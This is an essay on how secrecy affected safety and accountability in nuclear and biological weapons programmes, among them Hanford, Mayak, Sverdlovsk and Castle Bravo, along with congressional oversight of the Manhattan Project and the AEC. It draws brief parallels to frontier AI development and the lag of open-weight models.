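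The release of o1-preview showed that the approach worked, much as Hiroshima had for the bomb. DeepSeek may also have trained on OpenAI's outputs. The American agencies say that it targeted reasoning abilities in American models to train R1, while DeepSeek has denied copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. Whether or not it did, concealing the method did not preserve OpenAI's lead for long. The lead is longer if counted from the breakthrough instead of the release, since press reports about OpenAI's reasoning project date from November 2023, at least 14 months before R1. Both intervals fall within Ord's range.

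Other open-weight models have lagged by similar amounts. By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private figure may be more realistic, because developers can tune their models to public tests.

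It is unclear whether open models' lag behind closed ones is shrinking. Mozilla found that the length of task open models can handle was doubling every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed ones. If those rates continued, the gap would close. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

These figures suggest that a company that releases its best model can expect a lead of between two and ten months. They reflect everything competitors do to catch up, including their own research, so they don't show how much longer the lead would last if nobody copied anything.

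A developer can prevent distillation by keeping a model entirely to itself, since competitors can't query a model they can't access. Its lead should last longer, although thieves might still take the weights and researchers might still leave. But announcing what the model has done may still reveal useful information. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld the methods behind their December 2026 findings about internet cryptography, yet anyone with a comparable model now knows that the search is worth running. If open-weight models reach that level within a year or two, other people could repeat the search while some systems still rely on the older encryption.

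## Did secrecy make the work more dangerous?

Secrecy may be worthwhile if it delays a rival by a year or two, but it also keeps information from the people who live near the work. Researchers have enough evidence to estimate the harm in three cases: the American plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State; its Soviet counterpart, Mayak; and a military biology site in the city of Sverdlovsk.

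### Iodine from Hanford

Workers at Hanford irradiated uranium in reactors, then dissolved it in acid to extract the plutonium. The acid also freed iodine-131, a radioactive gas, which went up the stacks and settled on the surrounding farmland. Cows ate it with the grass and passed it into their milk. The iodine collected in the thyroid glands of children who drank the milk.

Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so the plant could have avoided most of the problem by letting the fuel stand for a few months, but during the war nobody wanted to wait. In *Radiation Dose Estimates from Hanford Radioactive Material Releases to the Air* (1994), an independent panel of scientists estimated the releases at 557,000 curies (a unit of radioactivity) by the end of 1945, 96,000 in 1946 and 32,000 in 1947.

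Hanford's safety staff knew early on that iodine was the most urgent hazard, but they did not know that people were also taking it in through milk, which gave them 10 to 100 times the dose they got from breathing. According to the Technical Steering Panel, scientists recognised this only in the mid-1950s, and nobody had tested milk for iodine in the years of the largest releases.

Secrecy made it harder to check for contamination and to prepare for accidents. ACHRE, the committee that President Clinton set up in 1994 to investigate Cold War radiation experiments, quotes a Hanford biologist, Karl Herde, on how he checked farm animals in 1946. Two security agents introduced him to farmers as Dr George Herd of the Department of Agriculture, supposedly there to test an instrument that measured the vigour of livestock. He held the probe to an animal's thyroid while the owner was looking away.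 Nobody could tell the farmers what he found without exposing the pretence. General Groves had already refused to let DuPont, which ran the plant during the war, practise an evacuation, because he thought it would destroy the project's security.

### The Green Run

Hanford's largest one-day release was almost certainly a deliberate one. After the first Soviet bomb test in 1949, the US Air Force wanted to find out how much plutonium the Soviets were making by detecting the gases their plants gave off. Hanford's own emissions had become too low to practise on, since aircraft could not detect its gases more than two miles away. The Air Force, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and General Electric, by then the contractor, agreed to increase the plant's emissions for one night.

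On 3 December 1949, workers dissolved "green" fuel that had cooled for only 16 days instead of the usual 90 to 100. A quarter of the iodine-131 remains after 16 days, compared with about one part in 4,000 after 96 days. The workers also left off the scrubbers, which normally removed about 90 per cent of the iodine from the exhaust. About 8,000 curies of iodine-131 went up the stack. *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, puts the total for all radioactive material at almost 28,000 curies.

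The plan required weather that would keep the gas off the ground until it was well diluted. The weather didn't meet that requirement, but Jack Healy of the plant's safety division decided to go ahead. The plume hung over the area for several days, and nobody warned the neighbours. Readings on plants reached 400 times the level that scientists then considered safe for livestock over the long term.

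Hanford's manager, Herbert Parker, called the risk "negligible" but wrote that his safety staff would resist a repeat. Healy said much later that Parker would have objected strongly if he had known about the danger from milk. The experiment also seems to have been of little use. ACHRE found that a 1952 AEC report on atomic intelligence mentions the Green Run only in a list of occasions when staff used a certain instrument.

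ACHRE accepted that the purpose of the Green Run had to be secret, since the Soviets could have hidden their plants better had they known it. But the committee distinguished between concealing a government's reason for taking a risk, its methods, and the risk itself. Before many nuclear tests, officials warned the public of a hazard without explaining the bomb. ACHRE did not judge whether officials could have done the same at Hanford.

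### Working out the doses forty years later

Nobody measured the thyroids of Hanford's neighbours during the big releases, so scientists had to reconstruct the doses from old records. The Department of Energy released thousands of pages about Hanford in 1986 and hired the Battelle laboratory to study them. Many residents trusted neither the department nor Battelle, and the region's states and Native American tribes insisted that independent scientists direct the work. In 1992 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) took over the funding.

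The scientists linked four computer models. The first used records of each load of fuel to estimate how much iodine left the stacks every hour. The second used weather records to estimate how much reached each of more than 2,000 places every day. The third estimated how much passed through grass, hay and cows into milk and other foods, and the fourth calculated a person's dose from age, address and diet. Since most of the inputs were uncertain, they ran the models with many plausible combinations of values. They reported a middle estimate and a range that had a 90 per cent chance of containing the true dose.

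The worst case was an infant in western Franklin County in 1945 whose family had a cow on fresh pasture. The child's thyroid received an estimated 192 rad, with a range from 45 to 824. American guidelines now recommend protective iodine tablets for children who are likely to receive 5 rad. Milk from a cow on stored feed would have given about a fifth of the dose, because the iodine decayed in storage. A similar infant in the far north-west of the study area received about 0.05 rad.

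These models can't be used to determine what dose a particular person received, because that depends on how much milk the person drank as a child in 1945, which cow it came from, and how readily their body took up iodine. The scientists could check parts of the models against old measurements, such as those from a 1960s experiment in which a Hanford researcher regularly ate contaminated whitefish and had the radioactivity in his body measured every week. But they had no thyroid measurements to check the final doses against.

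Another team ran the Hanford Thyroid Disease Study, which looked for thyroid disease in people who had been small children near Hanford. Starting from 5,199 birth records, the team found about 3,440 of these people, and doctors who did not know their doses examined their thyroids. CDC's *HTDS Guide*, a summary of the study, reports that people with high doses had thyroid disease about as often as people with low doses.

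The Hanford study is good evidence against a large effect, but a small one could have escaped notice. On the researchers' assumptions, the group should have had about 34 thyroid cancers, 19 of which would have occurred without Hanford. They found 20, and could estimate doses for only 14 of those people. In its *Review of the HTDS Draft Final Report*, the National Research Council praised how the team had found and examined people but thought it had understated the uncertainty in the doses. For 38 per cent of the participants, no relative was available to say how much milk they had drunk. Errors in the dose estimates mix up people with high and low doses, which can hide a real link. The final study tried to allow for these errors and still found no link, though the CDC says this does not prove that the radiation harmed nobody.

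Secrecy kept Hanford's neighbours from taking a cheap precaution, feeding their cows hay for a few weeks, but nobody has shown that the secrecy made many of them ill.

### The Techa River

The harm at Mayak is easier to detect. The plant discharged liquid waste into the Techa, a small river in the southern Urals that villagers used for drinking and cooking. According to *Breast cancer incidence following low-dose rate environmental exposure*, the discharges totalled 76 million cubic metres and 2.75 million curies, about 95 per cent of it between March 1950 and November 1951. Strontium from the waste lodged in the villagers' bones, and caesium irradiated them from outside their bodies.

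After a survey in 1951 found heavy contamination, the plant began sending much of its waste to Lake Karachai, which has no outlet, instead of the river. The authorities closed off stretches of the river and moved some of the villages without telling people the real reason. When the lake partly dried out in 1967, wind spread the contaminated sediment over a wider area, as Rühm, Wojcik and Friedl (2025) recount in *Radiation studies in the Southern Urals*.

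Researchers listed people who had lived along the river, estimated each person's dose, and followed them for decades to see whether those with higher doses died of cancer more often. *Solid cancer mortality in the Techa River cohort (1950-2007)* counts 2,303 deaths from solid cancers (those that form tumours, unlike leukaemia). It estimates that a dose of one gray, or 100 rad, raised the risk of such a death by 61 per cent, with an uncertainty range of 4 to 127 per cent. Most people received much less than a gray, so the radiation accounts for about 50 of the deaths, or 2 per cent.

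The proportion is much higher for leukaemia, which is rarer and more sensitive to radiation. *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* describes an analysis that linked about 40 per cent of 50 leukaemia deaths to the contamination. The paper also mentions reports of chronic radiation sickness and of more stillbirths in the upper villages. Those reports are harder to assess because they don't rest on the same long follow-up.

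Nobody can say which of the 2,303 deaths were the fifty extra ones. The studies also show little about particular cancers. Davis, Krestinina and colleagues (2015), in *Solid Cancer Incidence in the Techa River Incidence Cohort*, followed 17,435 people and found clear effects of radiation only for cancers of the oesophagus and uterus. They think radiation probably raised the risk of most other solid cancers too, but the numbers were too small to show it.

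The doses are again reconstructions. Researchers have checked some of them against teeth, because enamel keeps a trace of the radiation it has absorbed. *EPR-based uncertainty validation of the calculated external doses* describes this method, which checks only radiation from outside the body, although strontium did much of its damage from inside. Some errors also affect many people at once. If the records overstate what entered the river in a given month, the calculated doses for everyone downstream are too high, and studying more villagers won't correct the error. The newest dose system therefore calculates many possible doses for each person. *Dose estimates and their uncertainties for use in epidemiological studies* reports results for 48,036 people exposed to radiation from the river or the later explosion at Mayak.

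Soviet scientists had been collecting data on the region since the early 1950s, long before the villagers learned what had happened to them. Western researchers joined in the 1990s, but the US Department of Energy stopped its support after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. In *Mortality and Cancer Incidence in the Techa River and 1957 Accident*, a set of workshop slides, Preston (2024) projected that about 950 of the 12,336 cohort members alive in 2017 would die of solid cancers by the end of 2029. The estimates would become more precise if researchers keep recording these deaths.

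### The explosion that the CIA kept to itself

On 29 September 1957, a buried tank of concentrated waste exploded at Mayak. Its cooling had failed, the liquid had boiled off, and the dry salts had heated up until they exploded. Of roughly 20 million curies in the tank, about 2 million drifted north-east over farms and villages. A regional newspaper explained the glow in the sky as the northern lights. The authorities moved about 10,000 people over the next two years, many of them after they had eaten contaminated food for months.

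The CIA had reports of an accident by about 1959, according to papers it released in 1977 under the Freedom of Information Act, but it did not tell the public. The anti-nuclear writer Anna Gyorgy, who studied the files, thought the agency wanted to protect the young American nuclear industry. It may equally have wanted to protect its sources.

Either way, people who managed similar waste elsewhere did not hear about it. When the exiled Soviet biologist Zhores Medvedev mentioned the disaster in *New Scientist* in 1976, Sir John Hill, the head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority, dismissed the story as rubbish. American officials began to treat some of Hanford's underground waste tanks as a possible explosion hazard only around 1990, and they took years to conclude that the danger was remote. An earlier warning might not have changed much, since the tanks held different chemicals, but engineers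 could have considered the risk thirty years sooner.

### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, dozens of people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million, died of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American agencies suspected a leak from Compound 19, a military site in the Soviet biological weapons programme.

Both explanations were possible, because livestock in the region did sometimes catch anthrax. When Soviet doctors presented the meat theory in the United States in 1988, several independent scientists who heard them, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found it plausible. Meselson asked to visit the city and got there in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

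The KGB had confiscated the hospital records. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes how the team worked around this. They checked a list of 68 dead, which the Russian government had used to compensate families, against gravestones, hospital lists and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. The autopsies were important because they showed whether victims had inhaled or swallowed the spores, and *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) had already reported that they had inhaled them. The team also interviewed relatives and survivors to find out where each person had been in early April. It gathered details of 66 people who died and 11 who survived.

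The researchers could map the probable daytime locations of 66 of these 77 people. Sixty were in a strip about four kilometres long, running south from Compound 19 to the edge of the city. Sheep and cows had died in six villages farther along the same line, out to 50 kilometres.

The investigators used wind records to date the release to Monday 2 April. Five victims who lived and worked outside the strip had attended classes for army reservists inside it, starting that Monday, and the first known victim fell ill on 4 April. Between those dates, the wind at the city's airport blew along the strip only on the Monday, from early morning until evening. During the rest of the month it blew from that direction less than 2 per cent of the time. Bad meat would not explain why people and sheep died in a straight line downwind of a weapons laboratory.

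The paper's estimate of how much anthrax escaped is much less certain. About 2 per cent of the workers in a ceramics workshop 2.8 kilometres from the site died. If a dose of 8,000 spores kills half of the people who inhale it, and people differ widely in susceptibility, then a dose of nine spores would kill 2 per cent. On those assumptions, a standard model of how smoke disperses implies a release of about four billion spores, which weigh a few milligrams. Under another set of assumptions, the release was 150 times larger, or nearly a gram.

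Meselson and colleagues did no interviews inside Compound 19 and could not say what its staff were doing that day or why the spores escaped. They also could not explain why nobody under 24 caught the disease. Ken Alibek, a former senior official of the weapons programme, later wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter and the next shift had started the machinery without it. He heard this secondhand from colleagues.

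The dates suggest that secrecy led to more deaths here. Victims most often fell ill nine or ten days after breathing in the spores, and antibiotics can prevent the disease during that time. But the military told nobody what was making people ill, not even the local health authorities, who might have saved more people if they had known, according to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*. The city's doctors identified anthrax themselves on 11 April. At least 21 people had died by the end of that day, going by the dates in the list of cases, and about 40 more died afterwards.

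Doctors gave antibiotics to patients' households and vaccinated about four-fifths of the 59,000 people they considered eligible. But the authorities also put up posters about uninspected meat, burned meat at roadblocks and had stray dogs shot, none of which could help people who had inhaled spores. The number of people an honest warning on 2 April would have saved depends on when the staff of Compound 19 noticed the leak, which is still unclear.

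### Who didn't know, and why

Secrecy did not cause all of this harm. Hanford was working to a wartime deadline, and no outside expert knew about iodine in milk either. An open plant with the same deadline might have released just as much iodine. But its neighbours could have asked questions, and a dairy scientist or a vet might have thought of the risk from milk sooner.

Compartmentalisation created dangers inside the Manhattan Project. Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, later told how his colleague Emilio Segrè visited the uranium plant at Oak Ridge and saw workers moving tanks of uranium solution without special care, because they did not know what the uranium was for. The army officers in charge knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, but not that a far smaller amount can start a chain reaction in water, which slows the neutrons. The army at first wanted to keep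 the plant's staff ignorant. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of Los Alamos, sent Feynman to say that the laboratory could not take responsibility for Oak Ridge's safety unless the staff were told, and the army agreed.

Officials also got used to keeping secrets for reasons that had little to do with an enemy. In 1946 Oppenheimer asked for all reports on health problems at Los Alamos to be classified separately, apparently to protect the project from lawsuits, according to an internal memo. Two years later, the AEC's insurance branch warned that a report on blood changes in ten workers might have "a shattering effect on the morale of the employees". In 1954 Parker thought it might be necessary to close parts of the Columbia River to fishing, but Hanford issued no warning about the fish for many years, partly because the figures could have revealed how much plutonium it made and partly because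 of how the public would react.

Nobody independent was in a position to object. When the army tested radiological weapons in Utah from 1949, it appointed a safety panel of outside experts, but the chairman, Joseph Hamilton, was enthusiastic about the weapons. ACHRE judged that the panel as a whole had behaved responsibly. Hamilton proposed telling the public about the tests, but officials refused.

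An outside check could work even under secrecy. When the AEC took over Hanford in 1947, it set up an advisory panel, which concluded that wartime levels of risk were no longer acceptable. By 1949 the plant's daily iodine emissions had fallen to a thousandth of their wartime peak, without the public knowing about any of this. This supports giving a few inspectors access to secret work, though the Green Run took place that same year with the AEC's agreement.

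Secrecy also keeps lessons from the people best placed to use them, as when the CIA withheld what it knew about the Mayak accident. If an AI company hides an incident with an unreleased model, its competitors may repeat it.

### One calculation right, one wrong

Closed programmes sometimes handled serious risks well. At a secret meeting in Berkeley in July 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. If the explosion were hot enough to fuse nitrogen in the air, the fusion would release more energy, and if the air gained energy faster than it lost it, the reaction would spread around the world. Hans Bethe soon found that Teller had made some unjustified assumptions and that this was extremely unlikely to happen.

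Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller presented a fuller calculation in a secret report in August 1946, a year after the first bomb test. They did not know how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed a rate near the highest they thought possible. Even then, they found that hot air at any temperature would radiate energy away faster than fusion could supply it. The margin was smallest at an extreme temperature, where the losses were still about 1.6 times the gains. They got the answer right, though they recommended further work because the argument was complicated and no experiment had tested it.

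On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected an explosion equal to about 6 million tonnes of TNT and got 15 million. The designers knew that the lithium-6 in the fuel would produce tritium, which feeds the fusion reaction. More than half of the lithium was another kind, lithium-7, which they treated as practically inert. But the very fast neutrons in the explosion split lithium-7 too, producing a lot of extra tritium.

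Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat with 23 men on board, one of whom died that September. The US Navy did not evacuate the people of Rongelap, the worst-hit inhabited atoll, until about two days after the test. The AEC announced that there were no burns, which was untrue, and the United States would not tell the fishermen's Japanese doctors what the fallout contained.

The official list of exposed islands also turned out to be unreliable. In 1987 Hamilton, van Belle and LoGerfo reported screening 7,266 Marshall Islanders for thyroid nodules (lumps in the gland). On 12 atolls that had supposedly escaped the fallout, between 0.9 and 10.6 per cent of people had them. The researchers used an atoll's distance from the test as a stand-in for the dose, which is crude because fallout follows the wind.

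Similar people did the atmospheric ignition and Castle Bravo calculations, in the same secrecy, so secrecy alone can't explain why the Bravo calculation failed. How they framed the problem probably mattered more. Somebody had already raised the possibility that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and the physicists used pessimistic figures to see whether it could happen. For Bravo, they wanted a best estimate of the yield, and nobody seems to have thought that lithium-7 needed checking.

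More reviewers might have caught the mistake if they had known what was in the bomb, since physicists elsewhere could study how lithium reacts with fast neutrons. An earlier American error came to light because a second team was allowed to see the work. According to Ord, the American programme went two years without considering a uranium bomb that used fast neutrons, the only kind that works, until British scientists pointed out the omission.

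### Did open programmes do better?

Three Mile Island, a commercial nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, had a partial meltdown on 28 March 1979, five days before the leak at Sverdlovsk. Reporters were at the gates the same day. On 30 March the governor advised pregnant women and small children nearby to leave. A presidential commission published its findings that October, and by the end of the year the industry had founded an institute through which plants could share lessons from accidents.

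ACHRE's report lists the accident beside several secret releases. The table below uses its figures.

| Event | Programme | Main release, in curies | Estimated cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford, 1945–1947 | Military, closed | 700,000 of iodine-131 | 1.6 thyroid cancers among 3,200 people |
| Green Run, 1949 | Military, closed | 8,000 of iodine-131 | 0.04 among 30,000 people |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Commercial, licensed | 15 of iodine-131; 10 million of noble gases | 0.7 deaths among 2 million people |
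| Chernobyl, 1986 | Civilian, in a secretive state | 17 million of iodine-131, and nearly 3 million of caesium | 17,400 deaths among 2.9 billion people |

The estimates come from models and are very rough. ACHRE's estimate is 1.6 thyroid cancers from Hanford's early operations among 3,200 people, while the thyroid study's estimate is about 15 extra cases in a group of nearly the same size.

Three Mile Island, the open plant, released less iodine than Hanford, but the comparison isn't fair to Hanford. Three Mile Island had a strong containment building and thirty more years of experience to draw on, and it didn't dissolve fuel in acid, as Hanford did. Openness also didn't prevent the accident at Three Mile Island. A similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant in 1977, and an engineer at the company that built both reactors had urged the company to warn its customers, but no warning reached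 Three Mile Island in time.

Chernobyl was a civilian plant, but its operators worked under Soviet secrecy. By 1983, Soviet specialists had learned that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the reactor's power. The operators did not properly understand this danger on the night of the accident.

The October 1957 fire at Windscale, a British military plutonium reactor, is a closer match for the Green Run. It released about 20,000 curies of iodine-131, more than twice as much as the Green Run. Officials tested the milk and within days banned sales from farms over about 500 square kilometres. The programme was hardly open, since the government withheld the full report on the causes, but the government did tell people about the hazard. British scientists also had an advantage over Hanford's in 1949, because by 1957 they knew that milk could carry iodine-131 to people.

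The closest comparison to Sverdlovsk in open research is probably the 1978 smallpox outbreak in Birmingham, England. A photographer who worked above a university's smallpox laboratory caught the disease and died. After doctors diagnosed her, health officials traced and vaccinated her contacts, and the only other person to fall ill was her mother. Smallpox, unlike anthrax, passes from person to person, so a cover-up in Birmingham could have killed far more people. But the comparison is limited because the laboratory was small and doctors already had a proven vaccine and long practice in containing the disease.

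These few famous accidents differ in date, country, urgency and technology as well as in openness. No country has made plutonium for bombs in a fully open programme, so nobody can compare two plants that differ only in secrecy. Open industries also report thousands of minor failures, while some accidents in closed programmes may never have come to light, which would make secret work look safer than it was.

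## Could closed programmes be held to account?

Legislators can ask the questions that people like Hanford's neighbours don't know to ask. During the war, though, most of Congress knew hardly more about the Manhattan Project than the neighbours did. In December 1942 Vannevar Bush, the engineer in charge of American wartime research, told President Roosevelt that defending the project's budget before a committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy". Roosevelt paid for the early work from discretionary funds, as Wellerstein recounts.

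In the same letter, Bush guessed that the bomb would cost $400 million, but it cost $2 billion. An open project might have overrun just as badly, since nobody had built the kind of plants it needed before, but its managers would have had to justify the increases to people who could refuse them.

The purpose of the bomb changed too. Scientists had started the work because they feared a German bomb and wanted an American one to deter its use. The people in charge later came to assume that they would use the first bombs whether or not the enemy had any, and the target shifted from Germany to Japan. Few people were in a position to question this. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* lists the group responsible for broad policy in the early years as Bush, his colleague James Conant, Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and the army's chief of staff, George Marshall.

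### What Congress knew

By 1944 the Manhattan Project needed more money than officials could quietly take from other army budgets. Stimson and Bush went to the leaders of Congress, who hid $800 million in a military spending bill under the heading "expediting production". In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, the reporter Catie Edmondson says only seven or eight members knew what the money was for. One senator got a call an hour before the secret meeting telling him not to let even his staff know where he was going. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *How Not to Do History by the New York Times* (2024) describes the historian Barton Bernstein's criticism of Edmondson's own newspaper article for presenting the story as a discovery.

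Other members noticed that something large was absorbing money and workers. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Patterson, 1945), Robert Patterson, Stimson's deputy, recalled that a Senate committee on wartime waste, led by Harry Truman, had decided to visit the Hanford site and that the War Department had refused. Albert Engel, a Republican congressman from Michigan, had also wanted to look for waste, but Patterson had talked him out of it.

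In February 1945 Patterson asked a House subcommittee for permission to move more money to the project. He told its members that the army had spent $1.2 billion so far but declined to answer several other questions. They raised no objection. Engel, however, was angry, and at a meeting with Patterson and General Groves on 24 February he said he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Two friendlier congressmen suggested showing Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, roads and housing. Patterson recommended this because he thought it would satisfy Engel for a while.

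Engel eventually toured Oak Ridge with a few colleagues. Groves later wrote that they were so impressed that they asked whether the project needed more money, though Edmondson warns against trusting everything Groves wrote. At best, Engel could find out whether the army had overpaid for houses, but he had no chance to ask what the bomb was for or whether the country should use it.

### The Interim Committee

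Those questions went to a committee that Stimson set up in May 1945. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014), its members were Stimson and his assistant George Harrison, Bush, Conant, the physicist Karl Compton, Ralph Bard of the navy, William Clayton of the State Department, and James Byrnes, who represented President Truman. Four of the project's senior scientists advised them: Oppenheimer, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, Karl's brother. Atomic Archive's *The Interim Committee Report* records that on 1 June the committee also heard from executives of four of the project's contractors, including DuPont and Westinghouse.

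That day the committee recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible, without warning, against a war plant surrounded by workers' homes. No committee member was serving in Congress, and several had helped run the project they were now judging. Groves said the aim was less to get the committee's advice than to assure Americans and foreign leaders that the War Department had not decided alone. Bard later changed his mind and wrote to Stimson's office in late June that Japan should get a few days' warning.

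### The Franck Report and the Szilard petition

The best-known objections came from a committee of seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, which finished its report on 11 June 1945. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued that secrecy could protect the United States for a few years at most, because scientists elsewhere already understood the basic physics. They argued that a larger stock of bombs would not make the country safe, since an enemy could strike first and American industry was concentrated in a few big cities. They concluded that safety depended on an international agreement, and that other countries would be unlikely to trust a government that had prepared such a weapon in secret and used it without warning. They therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives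 of the United Nations.

They also addressed readers who thought an agreement was impossible. Using the bomb would start the arms race at once, they argued, so a country that expected a race should keep its rivals uncertain about the bomb for as long as it could. They thought other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, an estimate that proved far more accurate than the one Groves gave the Senate that November.

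Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. An aide told him, falsely, that Stimson was out of town, so he left it with an assistant. Stimson may never have read it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Arthur Compton had attached a note objecting that the report ignored the lives the bomb might save, and that unless the bomb was used, the world would have no adequate warning of what another war would be like.

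Although the report itself got no hearing, Compton and the other three scientific advisers did consider several versions of a demonstration. They reported on 16 June that they could propose none likely to end the war, and they may have been right. The Chicago scientists had also raised the broader question of how using the bomb would affect relations with the Soviet Union. The advisers responded mainly by recommending that the United States tell the Soviets and other allies about the bomb before using it, but Truman only hinted to Stalin that he had a new weapon.

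Leo Szilard, who had served on Franck's committee, had already appealed to Byrnes that spring. According to Ord, Szilard remembered Byrnes saying that Congress would want to know what it had got for $2 billion. If Szilard's memory was accurate, the prospect of having to justify the spending was itself a reason to use the bomb. The Franck Report addressed this concern by arguing that Americans had accepted their army stockpiling poison gas without using it, so they could accept the same of the bomb.

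In July Szilard collected signatures for *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945). The final version, dated 17 July, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed terms of surrender and Japan had refused them. Seventy people at Chicago signed, including Szilard. At Oak Ridge, the army stopped people from circulating the petition because it implied that a usable weapon existed. Compartmentalisation also limited the number of signatures, since most workers did not know about the bomb.

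Groves insisted that Szilard's petition go through official channels. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) traces it from Arthur Compton to Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy, and then to Groves, who kept it until August. Stimson's assistant filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it before Hiroshima. Ord writes that the petition went through Byrnes instead, perhaps because Byrnes had turned down Szilard's earlier memorandum.

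Groves was meanwhile collecting evidence against Szilard. On 4 July he wrote to Winston Churchill's scientific adviser to ask about the adviser's old meeting with Szilard, according to *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard*. The archive file with the petition also holds two later lists that sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and show when many of them left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, infers that officials used the lists for reprisals. Ord writes that Groves fired many of the signers.

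### What the president knew

The petition probably wouldn't have changed Truman's mind, but he may have needed it more than its signers realised. In a 2025 book, Wellerstein argues that Truman never really decided to drop the bomb, but let his subordinates carry on with a plan he had inherited. His one real intervention was to support Stimson, who wanted to spare the old capital, Kyoto. *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility* (2026) summarises the case that Truman came away believing Hiroshima was a purely military target, and that the second bomb, on Nagasaki, took him by surprise.

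Some of the evidence about what Truman knew is indirect. Publishers Weekly's *The Most Awful Responsibility* mentions that Stimson's notes never record him telling Truman that civilians would die, though he may have done so without noting it. A draft announcement given to Truman also named the "Nagasaki Naval Base" as a target. It is better established that on 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his express approval, and spoke of the horror of killing so many people. He had held that authority since April, but first used it to stop the atomic bombing when he learned what the bombs had done.

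### One commission to promote and to regulate

After the war, Congress wanted civilians to control the bomb programme, so the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred it to the five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which took over on 1 January 1947. The Act also gave the AEC power over "restricted data", which Wellerstein (2012), in *A tale of openness and secrecy*, calls a new and sweeping category. Information about making atomic weapons was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, unless the AEC released it.

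Congress did not want to be shut out of the nuclear programme again, so the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives. The Act required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". The committee could see secrets, hold hearings and write legislation, which gave Congress much more oversight than it had in 1944. For many years the rest of Congress largely followed the committee's lead.

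A second Act, in 1954, let private companies own reactors. The AEC now had to encourage a nuclear power industry, license its plants and protect the public from them, while still making bombs. These duties could conflict. A commissioner who demanded an expensive safety feature might slow the industry's growth, which was one measure of his own success.

In 1956 a conflict became public over Fermi 1, an experimental reactor that a group of companies wanted to build near Detroit. The AEC's safety advisers wrote that they did not yet have enough information to be sure it would be safe there. The AEC approved construction anyway and tried to keep the advisers' letter confidential. One commissioner, Thomas Murray, told Congress about the letter, and Clinton Anderson, who led the Joint Committee, took up the case. In 1957 Congress made the safety advisers' committee permanent by law and required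 the AEC to publish its reports on reactor licences. Fermi 1 was built, and in October 1966 part of its fuel melted, though little radioactivity escaped.

The Joint Committee did its job in this case partly because Anderson distrusted the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, and favoured public power over private utilities. The committee's members were usually as keen on nuclear energy as the AEC was, and often pressed it to move faster. They had the information to object to more than they did, but they had spent years building up the programme and seldom wanted to slow it down.

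Outsiders eventually forced the change. In 1971 a federal court ruled that the AEC had failed to take a new environmental law seriously enough. Public hearings on emergency cooling systems began the next year, and some of the AEC's own specialists testified that they doubted the systems would work as designed. In October 1974 Congress abolished the AEC. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing civilian reactors in January 1975, and another agency, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over research and the weapons plants. Congress broke up the Joint Committee in 1977.

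The presidential commission on Three Mile Island found in 1979 that some of the old promotional attitude survived among the regulators even after regulation was separated from promotion. The split also left out the most secret sites, Hanford and the other weapons plants, where the Department of Energy continued to judge the safety of its own work.

### The plutonium injections

Between 1945 and 1947, researchers injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, five with polonium and six with uranium, according to ACHRE's final report (1995). They wanted to protect bomb workers, who could take in plutonium without anyone knowing how much stayed in their bodies. Giving patients a known amount and measuring how much they excreted each day would show how doctors could estimate the amount in a worker's body from his urine. The first patient was Ebb Cade, who was in hospital at Oak Ridge after a car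 accident.

An army doctor, Hymer Friedell, oversaw that injection. In December 1946 he recommended releasing a report on two of the Chicago patients, because he thought it contained nothing that had to be kept secret under the rules. An AEC officer disagreed, writing in February 1947 that the report could expose the government to "a devastating lawsuit" (ACHRE, *The AEC's Reaction*). The officer thought the patients had probably agreed to the injections, but the report did not include this and the AEC had no documents to prove it.

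On 17 April Colonel O. G. Haywood made this caution a general policy in a memorandum asking the AEC's declassification staff to withhold any document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". ACHRE's notes to *Chapter 13* identify the memorandum and show that two years later public relations and insurance officials were still reviewing medical reports before release.

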